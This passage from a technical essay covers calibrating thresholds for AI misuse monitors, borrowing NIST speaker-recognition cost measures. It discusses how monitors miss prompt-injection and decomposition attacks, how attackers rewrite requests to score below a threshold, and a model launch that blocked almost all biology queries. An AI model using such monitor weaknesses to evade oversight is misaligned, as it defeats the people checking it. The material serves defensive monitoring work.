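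In 2012 NIST began to average the costs at two values of β. It said the average would be more stable and would require teams to produce well-calibrated scores over a wider range. NIST (2016) replaced the extreme prior of 0.001 with 0.005, and NIST (2018) used a separate prior of 0.05 for speech taken from online videos. These priors are assumptions about an application and need not match the test data. In the 2021 audio test, about 2% of trials had the target speaker.

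### Actual cost, minimum cost and calibration loss

The actual cost is the cost at the threshold fixed in advance, which in NIST's evaluations has been log β since 2012. The minimum cost is the lowest cost that any threshold gives on the test data, and evaluators can find it only once they have the correct answers. The calibration loss is the actual cost minus the minimum cost.

Suppose the monitor in the example outputs likelihood ratios eight times too high: 1,600, 200, 40, 8 and 0.5. The order of the cases is the same, so the AUROC and the minimum cost of 0.70 don't change. But at a β of 50 the monitor now also flags scores of 4, and its actual cost is 0.90, so the calibration loss is 0.20.

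Minimum cost is useful early in development, when researchers want to know what a system could achieve with a good threshold. *Development of ABC Systems for the 2021 Edition of NIST Speaker Recognition* (Alam, Beneš and colleagues, 2022) uses it to compare three variants of one system on the 2021 audio test, with minimum costs of 0.657, 0.563 and 0.507. An operator who has to commit to a threshold will incur the actual cost, which may be much higher.

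The evaluation results show that thresholds can be well placed for new recordings, but this is far from guaranteed. In 2021 the trials included pairs of recordings in different languages, and pairs with one telephone call and one video. *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the leading audio systems were still well calibrated. When teams combined voice with face recognition, costs fell substantially but calibration losses remained high, mainly because of the face scores.

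*The NIST CTS Speaker Recognition Challenge* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) reports that most systems in the telephone-speech challenge had small calibration losses, although NIST had not disclosed where the recordings came from. The winning team had calibrated its systems on development data from 2019, according to *THUEE system description for NIST 2020 SRE CTS challenge* (2022). This is encouraging, but the teams could submit up to three times a day and see their results on a live leaderboard, and an operator has no such help before deployment. Losses were also small on a second set of speakers, for which NIST updated the results only periodically.

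The table gives exact figures for three audio systems. The first comes from *STC speaker recognition systems for the NIST SRE 2021* (2021). *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24*, by Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues, describes the other two, which come from a joint team of Johns Hopkins University and MIT.

| System and data | Minimum cost | Actual cost | Calibration loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| STC, 2021 development data | 0.216 | 0.220 | 0.004 |
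| JHU-MIT Res2Net, 2024 test | 0.671 | 0.686 | 0.015 |
| JHU-MIT Res2Net, 2021 development data | 0.453 | 1.715 | 1.262 |
| JHU-MIT Wav2Vec2, 2024 test, calibrated on held-out speakers | 0.374 | 0.395 | 0.021 |
| JHU-MIT Wav2Vec2, 2024 test, calibrated on speakers used to adapt it | 0.379 | 1.04 | 0.66 |

The tiny loss in the STC row is weak evidence, because teams could use the development data to build and tune their systems. The Res2Net rows show how much the loss can depend on the data. The team had adapted this system's scoring to English, Arabic and French, the languages of the 2024 test. The system separated speakers better on the 2021 recordings, which were in English, Cantonese and Mandarin. Its equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent) was 6.9% instead of 8.8%. But its actual cost on those recordings was 1.715, much worse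 than never raising an alarm.

The Wav2Vec2 rows differ mainly in the scores that the team used for calibration. The team adapted the system to all 20 development speakers supplied by NIST and then scored the same 20. Those scores looked better than they would have for new speakers, with an equal error rate of 2.6% compared with 4.3% on the test. Calibrating on them gave an actual cost of 1.04. When the team adapted the system to ten speakers at a time and calibrated on scores for the other ten, the actual cost was 0.395. During the evaluation, the team did not know which calibration to trust and blended them, which gave an actual cost of 0.457.

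A threshold chosen on held-out data can still be badly placed for new data. *LEAP System for SRE19 CTS Challenge* (2020) found the best threshold on 2018 development data and shifted its system's scores so that this threshold matched NIST's. On the 2019 test, the actual cost was far above the minimum.

### Cllr, a cost over all thresholds

The actual cost depends only on which side of the threshold each case falls. In the example with a β of 50, suppose the monitor outputs a likelihood ratio of 49 for a score of 4, when the true ratio is 25. The cost is still 0.70, since both ratios are below 50. But if the operator later decides that a miss is one and a half times as bad as a false alarm, β falls to about 33, and the monitor starts to raise alarms at a score of 4 even though the true ratio is still below the threshold.

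The log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, measures the accuracy of the ratios themselves. NIST took it from a 2006 paper by Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez. If *r* is the likelihood ratio that the system outputs for a case, then

Cllr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/*r*) over bad cases + mean of log₂(1 + *r*) over harmless cases].

A system that always outputs a ratio of 1 has a Cllr of 1, while a perfect system's Cllr approaches 0. Confident mistakes raise Cllr sharply. For example, a bad case with a ratio of 1/1,000 counts as about 10 in the mean for bad cases. Cllr is also proportional to the error rate at the Bayes threshold, added up over all priors on a log-odds scale, so it reflects how well the scores would serve operators with very different values of β.

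Cllr also has a minimum, which evaluators find by replacing the scores with the likelihood ratios that give the lowest Cllr on the test data, without letting a higher score get a lower ratio. The pool adjacent violators algorithm finds these ratios by merging neighbouring groups of scores wherever their ratios are in the wrong order. The minimum measures how well the system separates the two classes, and the gap between Cllr and its minimum measures how far the original scores were from being correct likelihood ratios over the whole range.

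In the example, the correct ratios give a Cllr of 0.40, which is also the minimum. With ratios eight times too high, Cllr rises to 0.68, so the gap is 0.28.

Like AUROC, Cllr gives weight to thresholds that an operator would never use. In the example, 0.47 of the 0.68 comes from harmless cases with scores of 1 or 2, and no operator with a β of 50 would set the threshold that low. NIST noted in 2012 that harmless cases which any sensible threshold rejects have a major influence on Cllr, and proposed a variant limited to low false-alarm rates. The actual cost is more relevant for a monitor with settled costs, while Cllr is more useful to a developer whose customers have different costs, or to an operator who expects to change the threshold.

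### Splitting the loss across conditions

When traffic comes from several conditions, a calibration loss can arise because the shared threshold is in the wrong place or because the conditions need different thresholds. We can calculate the loss exactly for conditions A and B from the previous section, whose scores differ only by a shift of one point. The table uses a β of 99 and weights the two conditions equally.

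| Threshold | Cost in A | Cost in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each: 3.03 in A, 4.03 in B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Best shared: 3.87 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Tuned on A, used in both: 3.03 | 0.63 | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| Tuned on B, used in both: 4.03 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

If an operator tunes the threshold on A and uses it in both conditions, the average cost is 1.44, compared with 0.63 when each condition has its own best threshold. Of the 0.81 difference, 0.71 comes from the placement of the shared threshold, and moving it from 3.03 to 3.87 would remove that part. The other 0.10 arises because the two conditions have different best thresholds, so even the best shared threshold has an average cost of 0.73. To remove it, the operator would have to change the scores or use a separate threshold for each condition.

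Tuning the threshold on B gives a cost only slightly above that of the best shared threshold, even though the monitor then misses 85% of the bad cases in A. This happens because the high β weights false alarms very heavily. If a miss were weighted 100 times as heavily as a false alarm, β would be about 1, and using either condition's best threshold in the other condition would raise the cost there from 0.13 to 0.31. An operator who considers silent misses the greater danger should therefore not copy NIST's β.

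A minimum cost calculated on pooled conditions hides the differences between their best thresholds. In the example, the pooled minimum is 0.73, and subtracting it from 1.44 gives a calibration loss of 0.71. This is 0.10 too low, because the pooled minimum includes that 0.10, where it looks like a failure to separate good cases from bad.

The figures that Villalba and colleagues published for their 2024 audio systems can be split the same way. They separate trials in which both recordings came from the same kind of source, telephone or video, from trials with one of each. For the system built only from NIST's common training data, the pooled minimum cost was 0.530 and the actual cost 0.541, an apparent loss of 0.011. Within the two kinds of trial, the losses were 0.051 and 0.045. The minimum costs for the two kinds average 0.494, so the pooled minimum included about 0.036 of disagreement,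 about three times the apparent loss. For the system with additional training data, the disagreement was about 0.005 and the placement loss 0.023. The two systems therefore needed different repairs, and the pooled figures alone would not have shown which repair each needed.

NIST's standard calculation takes account of different conditions, but it doesn't count the cost of their needing different thresholds as calibration loss. It divides the trials into partitions, such as men and women, or pairs in the same and in different languages. It calculates the actual cost in each partition at the same fixed thresholds and averages the results, so that a large partition does not dominate. The main 2021 audio test, for example, had 89,785 trials with a female target speaker and 25,216 with a male one. For the minimum cost, NIST gives the partitions equal weight, pools them and searches for a single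 threshold, so the minimum includes any cost that arises because the partitions need different thresholds. The telephone-speech challenge was a partial exception. NIST found a separate minimum for each of the two collections of recordings, so the cost of the collections needing different thresholds counted as calibration loss.

Averages can also hide a failure in one condition. If seven partitions had a cost of 0.63 and an eighth had 2.25, the average would be 0.83. The system would seem better than one that never raised an alarm, even though it would be far worse in the eighth partition.

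### Bayes decisions or a fixed false-alarm rate

Many operators of monitors ignore error costs and priors and choose the threshold that gives a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 1%, on past traffic. In *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?*, Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021) argue against this practice and for applying the Bayes threshold to calibrated likelihood ratios.

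Their main argument is that the costs and the prior still matter when they are left out. A false-alarm rate is a crude substitute for them, and choosing it badly does the same harm as choosing a cost badly. In condition A, for example, a false-alarm rate of 1% gives a miss rate of 25%, so at a β of 99 the cost is 0.25 + 0.99 = 1.24, which is worse than having no monitor. The 1% threshold would be best only if β were about 12. With one bad case in 100, that means treating a miss as about eight times as bad as a false alarm. Some operators may well hold that view, but an operator who starts from the 1% can set the threshold without considering it.

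Brümmer and colleagues add that the rate is exact only for the data used to set the threshold, and that the threshold cannot adjust when the costs or the prior change. They also claim that the method is poorly suited to reporting accuracy on independent data, since both error rates may differ there. This objection is weaker, because a tester can report both error rates measured on that data, as Gao did for monitors, or put them into the cost formula.

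Bayes decisions also answer the question in the paper's title. If calibration is perfect and misses and false alarms are weighted equally, the overall error rate is never higher than the smallest of π, 1 − π and the equal error rate. In condition A, where one case in 100 is bad, the Bayes threshold leads to about 63 errors per 10,000 cases (51 misses and 12 false alarms). Never raising an alarm would lead to 100 misses.

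The guarantee depends on calibration, which can fail when the data change. Brümmer and colleagues tested a standard system on three sets of recordings. On one set, which was very clean speech, the equal error rate was only about 0.1%, but the calibration was so bad that, for some priors, decisions based on the prior alone would have been better. A second system, trained on more varied recordings, was much better calibrated on all three sets.

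Neither approach therefore guarantees anything on unseen traffic, as Brümmer and colleagues acknowledge. A fixed false-alarm rate is easier to set because it requires only harmless cases, while estimating likelihood ratios also requires bad ones. An operator with few bad cases can still check a proposed false-alarm rate by working out which costs it implies and whether they are plausible.

### How far the parallel with monitors holds

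A monitor, like a system in a NIST evaluation, needs a threshold before anyone has seen the cases it will apply to. The definitions of actual cost, minimum cost and calibration loss therefore apply to monitors unchanged, although all three are harder to measure for monitors.

Monitors are tested on far fewer bad cases. The 2021 audio test had 132,038 trials with the target speaker, while Gao's AgentDojo test had 38 bad cases and Anthropic's test of its coding monitor had 52. Harmless cases can be scarce too. Gao's test had 75, too few for a cost with a large β to mean much. At a β of 99, a single false alarm would add 1.32 to the cost, enough by itself to make the monitor look worse than having no monitor.

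A large number of trials can also come from only a few independent sources. The 2021 development data for audio had 14,458 trials with the target speaker, but they came from only 20 people, five of them men. *The HCCL System for the NIST SRE21* (2022) describes a calibration that used gender and left a clear gap between actual and minimum cost on the test. The team blamed the shortage of male trials, and the gap shrank when it stopped using gender. Developers of a monitor would have a similar problem with a thousand variations on five jailbreaks.

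The classes are also less clear for monitors than for speaker recognition, where two recordings either come from the same speaker or don't (although NIST sometimes had to correct its labels by listening). Whether a biology question is misuse depends on a policy, and Anthropic changed that policy for Fable 5 within months. A score's likelihood ratio depends on which cases count as bad and how often each kind occurs, so a new policy or type of attack can make the old ratios wrong. The prior is also uncertain, because an operator has to estimate how much of the traffic is misuse, whereas NIST chooses its prior. An estimate ten times too high lowers log β by about 2.3.

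Finally, people adapt to monitors. The volunteers in NIST's recent recordings phoned friends and relatives and filmed themselves, with no reason to disguise their voices. An attacker can rewrite a request until it scores below the threshold, so the miss rate on new attacks may be higher than the rate measured on old ones, however well the developers calibrated the scores. Harmless traffic changes too, but rarely to defeat the monitor, and operators can collect plenty of it. They can therefore trust the false-alarm part of a measured cost more than the part from misses.

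## Deciding what counts as one alarm and how many false alarms are affordable

In speaker recognition, every trial ends in one decision, so an error rate is clearly a share of trials. A monitor watching an agent that works for an hour can have hundreds of chances to raise an alarm. The operator has to decide which of those chances to count together before a false-alarm rate or an error penalty means anything.

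### What to settle before the threshold

The operator first has to define the behaviour that the monitor should catch. Suppose a user asks an agent for something harmful and the agent refuses. An alarm is correct if the monitor is meant to catch malicious users, but false if it is meant to catch harmful actions. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this with copies of harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses instead of taking its first harmful action. They set thresholds that allowed alarms on at most 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts. Most of the language models they used as monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of the refusals when instructed to judge the agent's actions.

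The timing of the score limits what an alarm can achieve. The monitor in Anthropic's auto mode checks a command before it runs, so an alarm can stop it. A monitor that reads the finished transcript has more evidence, but by then the agent may have deleted files.

The operator also has to decide what an alarm triggers, since false alarms do less harm when the response is mild. For example, Anthropic considers it a far better experience for the user when Fable 5 switches to a weaker model than when the user gets a refusal.

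The operator has to choose the alarm unit, which means deciding whether to count alarms per message, action, task or session. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole output, so one suspicious step in a harmless answer makes the answer a false alarm. *E-valuator* (2025) scores each of an agent's actions but controls the false-alarm rate for the full sequence of actions, called the trajectory. Anthropic's published figures use different units for different products. Auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% is measured per tool call, while Fable 5's alarm rate, which was less than 5% at launch, is measured per session. Because the units differ, these two rates can't be used to tell which monitor interrupts its users more.

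### How false alarms add up over a task

Suppose a harmless task gives the monitor *n* chances to raise an alarm, and each has a probability *p* of doing so. If the chances are independent, the probability of no alarm at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

false-alarm rate per task = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| False-alarm rate per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 99.4% |
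| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

Steps in one task are rarely independent. Gao shows that without any assumption about how the steps are related, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of *p* per step can have a rate per task anywhere from *p* to *np*, capped at 100%, where *n* is the number of steps. The rate per task is *p* if the same few tasks raise a false alarm at every step, and *np* if no task raises more than one. At 5% per step, a ten-step task therefore has a false-alarm rate between 5% and 50%. Real rates are probably below the 40% that independent steps would give, because a file full of alarming words is likely to trigger the monitor each time the agent returns to it.

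More data on single steps cannot narrow this range. The operator has to measure whole tasks. If the monitor uses the same threshold at every step, the operator can simply use the highest score at any step as the score of the task. An operator who has only step-level data can divide the limit per task by the number of steps, so a limit of 1% per task would become 0.01% per step for tasks of 100 steps. This keeps the false alarm rate per task within the limit however the steps are related, but if false alarms cluster in a few tasks, the threshold will be much stricter than necessary and the monitor will miss more of what it should catch.

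The monitor in Anthropic's auto mode raises a false alarm on 0.4% of the harmless tool calls it checks. An alarm normally leads to one retry, so 100 harmless calls lead to 0.4 unnecessary retries on average, and the tool call is a reasonable unit for counting false alarms. If every alarm ended the session instead, the relevant rate would be the share of sessions with at least one false alarm. With the same monitor, that would be about 33% for sessions with 100 harmless calls, assuming independent errors. Anthropic acknowledges that even a 0.4% rate would then be a serious problem in long tasks.

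Retries add up in the same way. Each extra attempt gives a harmless case another chance to produce an unusually high score, so the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms within the same budget. Each case in Gao's AgentDojo test included up to ten attempts at one task, and Gao later recalculated the results for fewer attempts, setting a new threshold each time. At the 5% false-alarm budget, the text-only monitor detected 36% of bad cases with one attempt, 19% with three, 9% with five and 5% with ten. The trend is rough, because there were only 14 bad cases with one attempt and 38 with ten.

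The choice of attempt mattered even more. When Gao used only one of the ten attempts per case, detection at the 10% budget ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which attempt it was. Results from single attempts and results from repeated attempts can't substitute for each other, so an operator whose agents retry failed tasks needs a test that includes retries.

### How many alarms a review team can read

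Suppose an operator handles one million tasks a day, of which one in 10,000 is bad, and people review every alarm. The monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1% per task and a detection rate of 75%. It catches 75 of the 100 bad tasks and raises 9,999 false alarms, so reviewers read about 134 alarms for each bad task caught.

If the team can review only 200 alarms a day, the false-alarm rate has to be below 0.02%, because 0.02% of a million is already 200. How far below depends on how quickly detection falls as the threshold rises. The monitor in condition A of the earlier example has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 75% at a threshold of 2.33. To stay within 200 alarms a day, its threshold would have to rise to 3.58, which would lower the false-alarm rate to 0.017% and the detection rate to 28%.

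An automated second check can recover part of this loss. In auto mode, the second stage kept about 5% of the first stage's false alarms and 89% of its correct ones. If a second check did equally well here, the first threshold could be as low as 2.74.

| Policy | False alarms a day | Bad tasks caught | Alarms for people to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false-alarm rate | 9,999 | 75 | 10,074 |
| Threshold raised to fit 200 reviews | 172 | 28 | 200 |
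| Lower threshold with a second check | 145 | 54 | 198 |

The last row is optimistic because the second check may not be able to dismiss 95% of harmless tasks as the first threshold rises. The harmless tasks that still pass the first threshold look more like bad ones. Daily variation also matters. Even if alarms arrived independently, a team that can handle 200 a day and receives 200 on average would have too many on about half of all days, and one user's unusual project can set off dozens at once. An average of about 175 a day would be a safer target.

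Repeated false alarms also make people less willing to respond to later ones, according to *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026), which found that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors were on safe trajectories. In the first row of the table, over 99% of alarms are false because bad tasks are so rare.

### A false-alarm budget or a weighted cost

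Operators can state their goal in two ways. One is to set a false-alarm budget α and look for the threshold that

maximises the detection rate, provided that the false-alarm rate is at most α.

The other goal is to minimise a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, as NIST does with its detection cost. On a smooth ROC curve, each false-alarm budget corresponds to some pair of weights, so the two goals can lead to the same threshold, but they require the operator to know different things.

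A budget suits an operator with a fixed capacity, such as 200 reviews a day. It hardly depends on how common misuse is. If one task in 100,000 were bad, the team in the example could still handle a false-alarm rate of just under 0.02%. Pramod and colleagues chose a budget for these reasons and rejected the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, because it changes with the share of bad cases. The monitor with 75% detection and 1% false alarms would have an F1 of 0.85 on a test with equal numbers of good and bad tasks, but 0.015 on the million tasks above.

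A false-alarm budget forbids exceeding the limit but doesn't penalize false alarms below it. An operator with a budget of 1% therefore has no reason to stop at 0.5%, even if going from 0.5% to 1% would catch almost nothing more. Kramár and colleagues sometimes used hard limits on false alarms while developing their Gemini probes, but found the results confusing because of the sudden jumps at the limit.

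A weighted cost works better when each extra false alarm does a little more harm, for example by sending a user to a weaker model, or when some errors matter more than others. But the weights depend on how common misuse is, which the operator usually has to guess. In condition A, an operator who considers both errors equally harmful and believes that one task in 100 is bad would choose the threshold of 3.03. If only about one task in 1,000 is bad, β is about 990 instead of 99, and the normalised cost at that threshold is 1.72, which is worse than having no monitor. With the right guess, the normalised cost would be 0.86. The opposite mistake raises the cost much less here. An operator who believes that one task in 1,000 is bad when the true rate is one in 100 has a normalised cost of 0.79 instead of 0.63, although the monitor then misses 79% of bad tasks instead of 51%.

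An operator who has to guess the weights should calculate the threshold for several plausible values and compare how many false alarms and misses each would cause. Review capacity can still set an upper limit on alarms, while the weights determine how much of that capacity to use.

### The weights for Gemini's probes

Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds of their probes for cyberattack requests by minimising a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on hard harmless cases. These hard cases are legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a well-known breach happened. The team chose these weights because attacks are very rare and they wanted the probes to almost never flag ordinary prompts, but considered an occasional alarm on a hard case acceptable.

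These weights apply to error rates, and harmless prompts far outnumber attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, weights of 50 for false alarms and 5 for misses make one missed attack count about 1,000 times as much as one false alarm, even though the weight for false alarms is ten times larger.

The weight of 2 affected only the overall score on the test data. It did not affect the thresholds, because the data used to set them contained only ordinary prompts and short attacks. An operator who wants to limit false alarms on security questions would have to set the thresholds on data that includes such questions.

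The team first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after seeing extremely high miss rates. For the probe design the team chose for further experiments, the change lowered the miss rate on short attacks from 16.7% to 8.6% and raised the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. Some of the difference may come from the choice of training run, since the team trained each design 100 times and used these error weights to pick the best run. The overall test error was 0.88% before the change and 2.64% after, but comparing these figures can't show which version is better because they weight the errors differently.

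The team used a different formula in an early automated search for probe designs. It multiplied each error rate by a weight and took the largest result instead of the average. The weights were 200 for ordinary false alarms, 40 for false alarms on very long prompts, 6.7 for those on security questions and 4 for misses. Keeping the largest result below 1 means keeping these error rates below 0.5%, 2.5%, 15% and 25% respectively. Unlike an average, this formula does not let low error rates elsewhere offset a high rate of false alarms on long prompts.

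### Who bears the false alarms

A monitor can meet a false-alarm budget across all traffic and still exceed it in a small group of tasks. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text-only monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of harmless cases at the 5% budget. Both false alarms were in tasks that used the messaging service Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. Two alarms are too few to estimate that rate well.

When Fable 5 launched, fewer than 5% of all sessions triggered its safeguards, but most requests about biology and chemistry did. If 3% of sessions concerned these subjects and all of them fell back to a weaker model, they would add only three percentage points to the overall rate. That rate would still have met a 5% limit, even though a biologist would have found the model almost unusable for work.

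In August 2026, Anthropic explained that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. Misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. This is a defensible trade, but an operator can only make it knowingly by looking at the groups separately.

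As alternatives to an average budget, Gao suggests holding every group to the same limit or giving each group its own. With a single threshold, a common limit means the threshold must be high enough for the group with the highest harmless scores. In the earlier example, keeping false alarms at 1% in condition B reduced detection in condition A to 37%. Giving the higher-scoring group a larger budget avoids this, but its members are then interrupted more often. Per-step thresholds also unintentionally treat users unequally, because users with long tasks get more false alarms than users with short ones.

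### Alarms that come too early or too late

A detection rate for whole tasks usually counts an alarm at any point in a bad task as a success. Pramod and colleagues instead give credit only if the first alarm falls inside a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the user's or attacker's overall goal. In one of their transcripts, an agent drafts a phishing email, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first alarm at message 1 or message 71 gets no credit because it falls outside the window.

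The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts and covers two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In an injection attack, the attacker hides a harmful instruction in a tool's output. The table shows four monitors based on Gemma 4, an open Google model, that raise false alarms on at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor judges | AUROC, decomposition | Detected, decomposition | First alarm in window, decomposition | Detected, injection | First alarm in window, injection |
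|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The whole conversation | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | no usable threshold | no usable threshold |
| The agent's current action, given the conversation | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes that a first model extracts | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

On decomposition attacks, the monitor with the highest AUROC and detection rate had by far the lowest share of well-timed alarms. Nearly all the lost credit came from alarms raised before the window, often on preparatory steps. Starting the window four messages earlier raised five monitors' scores by 14 to 27 percentage points. The window's boundaries are also uncertain, because language models labelled the start of harm in the decomposition transcripts, and two of them chose the same message in only 27 of 40 transcripts.

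The scores are also somewhat higher than a monitor with a fixed threshold would achieve. Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best timing on the test data, and this threshold could differ from the one they used for the detection rate. When they chose it on separate data instead, the share of well-timed alarms on decomposition attacks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

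Whether an early alarm deserves credit depends on the response to it. An alarm that ends the session deserves credit because it prevents the harm, and the false-alarm budget already limits how often the monitor ends harmless users' sessions. If a person reviews the alarm instead and finds nothing wrong yet, they will probably dismiss it and let the agent continue. Giving that alarm full credit would overstate how much harm the monitor prevents.

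*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a monitor's first alarm on a misbehaving coding agent came at the first harmful step or within three steps after it. A guardrail with 847 fixed rules detected 86% of the bad trajectories, but only 23% of those alarms were on time, compared with 24% for random timing. As a result, only about 20% of all bad trajectories led to a timely alarm. Over three quarters of the guardrail's alarms on bad trajectories came while the agent was still doing legitimate work.

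Schirmer and colleagues measure delay differently, as the share of an unsafe output the model has produced before the alarm, so for them earlier is always better. On wrong solutions to maths problems, monitors with a single threshold raised the alarm about halfway through. *E-valuator*'s more complex method caught more of the wrong solutions, but much later. That method may still be preferable when a user reads the maths answer at the end. But if an agent can delete a database at any step, an operator may reasonably accept a lower detection rate to get alarms in time.

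## Setting the threshold from data

Once the operator has chosen an alarm unit and a false-alarm budget, they can set the threshold using a sample of harmless traffic. A threshold that meets the budget on the sample can still produce too many false alarms in use, even if the traffic never changes, because another sample of the same traffic would have given a different threshold.

### The steps in order

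The operator first freezes the monitor, including its weights, its instructions and the way it combines scores, because even a minor setting can change every score. Pramod and colleagues ran one monitor on the open model Qwen3.6 with default settings, and it used up its output allowance on reasoning before it gave a score. Their software then recorded the lowest score every time. The AUROC was 0.500, compared with 0.967 when they turned the reasoning off. The failure also reduced the number of distinct scores from 303 to 10, which an operator can spot without labels.

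Next, the operator collects harmless units that resemble deployment traffic and are independent of each other. Many sessions from a few users contain less information than the same number from many users, as with the speaker recordings that came from only 20 people. The operator then takes the highest score in each unit.

The operator should write down the rule for turning these scores into a threshold before anyone sees them. Finally, the operator applies the threshold once to separate test data and reports both error rates. If the operator then changes the threshold because the result is disappointing, a fair test needs new cases, since the original test data have now been used to set the threshold.

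### The plain quantile rule and its sampling error

The simplest rule is to set the threshold so that the share of harmless units above it equals the budget. With 1,000 harmless units and a budget of 1%, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score, which leaves ten units above it.

The false-alarm rate on the sample is then exactly 1%. The true rate, over all harmless traffic of the same kind, varies from sample to sample. It averages 1.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.33 percentage points, and exceeds 1% in 58% of samples. An operator who uses the plain rule is therefore slightly more likely than not to exceed the budget.

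Smaller samples make the error much larger. Pramod and colleagues applied the plain rule with a 10% budget to 58 harmless transcripts and measured the false-alarm rate on 525 others. Across twelve monitors, the realised rate ranged from 1.3% to 13.0%. The monitor at 1.3% missed 46% of the attacks, although another threshold within the budget would have missed only 14%. With 58 transcripts, sampling gives the realised rate a standard deviation of about four percentage points, so chance alone would rarely produce a rate as low as 1.3%. Tied scores, discussed below, probably contributed to the low rate.

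### A safer rule based on ranked scores

Gao used a rule that adds a safety margin, which he traces to earlier work on Neyman-Pearson classification. The operator uses the *r*-th highest of the *m* harmless scores as the threshold, and must determine how large *r* can be.

For each harmless unit in the sample, let *u* be the share of all harmless traffic that would score higher. If there are no ties, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The *r*-th highest score has the *r*-th smallest *u*, and that *u* is the false-alarm rate of a threshold placed there. This rate is at most *x* exactly when at least *r* of the *m* values of *u* are at most *x*. Each value is at most *x* with probability *x*, independently of the others, so

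Pr(false-alarm rate ≤ *x*) = Pr(at least *r* successes in *m* trials, each with probability *x*).

The right-hand side is the cumulative distribution function of a Beta(*r*, *m* − *r* + 1) distribution, which has a mean of *r*/(*m* + 1). To keep the false-alarm rate within a budget α with confidence 1 − δ, the operator chooses the largest *r* for which

Σ C(*m*, *k*) α^*k* (1 − α)^(*m* − *k*) ≤ δ, summed from *k* = 0 to *r* − 1.

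The sum is the probability that the true rate is above α. The table compares the two rules for a budget of 1% and a confidence of 95%. The last column gives the detection rate in condition A of the earlier example when the false-alarm rate equals the ranked rule's average. At a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, the detection rate there is 75%.

| Harmless units | Units above the threshold, plain rule | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1%, plain rule | Units above the threshold, ranked rule | Average true rate, ranked rule | Detection in A, ranked rule |
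|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 65% | 0 | 0.33% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 58% | 4 | 0.50% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 53% | 83 | 0.84% | 73% |

The safety margin lowers detection by 14 percentage points with 300 harmless units but by only two with 10,000. The plain rule remains unsafe with more data because its chance of exceeding the budget stays above one half, though the excess shrinks.

The 95% guarantee applies to one threshold, chosen once and used on traffic like the data it was chosen from. As Gao points out, it does not cover each user group separately, or a series of thresholds that the operator keeps revising. An operator who sets a separate threshold this way for each of 20 customers should expect, on average, up to one threshold to exceed the budget.

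### When there are too few harmless cases

The strictest threshold the rule allows is the highest harmless score in the sample, where *r* is 1. The condition then becomes (1 − α)^*m* ≤ δ, or

*m* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With fewer units than this, no threshold satisfies the rule. For 95% confidence the minimum sizes are as follows.

| False-alarm budget | Minimum number of harmless units | Average true rate at that minimum |
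|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 59 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 299 | 0.33% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.033% |

An operator with the minimum uses only about a third of the budget on average, and the threshold depends on a single case. If that case is an attack mislabelled as harmless, the threshold may end up above most other attacks. Operators can guard against this by reading the highest-scoring cases by hand and removing those that meet the written definition of misbehaviour. Removing harmless cases because they have inconveniently high scores would defeat the purpose of setting the threshold from data.

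Suppose an operator has 40 harmless tasks and wants a budget of 5%. One option is to set the threshold at the highest score and report a lower confidence. The chance that the true rate exceeds 5% is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so the confidence is 87%. A second option is to accept a budget of 10%, for which 40 tasks are enough, and make the response to an alarm milder. A third is to run the monitor without acting on its alarms until 19 more harmless tasks have come in.

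If alarms count per task, 40 tasks with 20 steps each are still only 40 independent units, so counting steps instead of tasks does not help. Fitting a smooth curve to the available scores and extrapolating it to rarer false alarms is also unsafe, because only the missing data could show whether the curve has the right shape. Gao avoids extrapolation, which is why his browser-agent monitor never raised an alarm. An operator in that position has no working monitor and needs another safeguard.

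### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a weaker alternative that needs less data. It keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget on average over all the samples that the operator might have drawn. Schirmer and colleagues apply it to language-model monitors. If *R* is the false-alarm rate on *n* harmless units, the operator picks the most sensitive threshold for which

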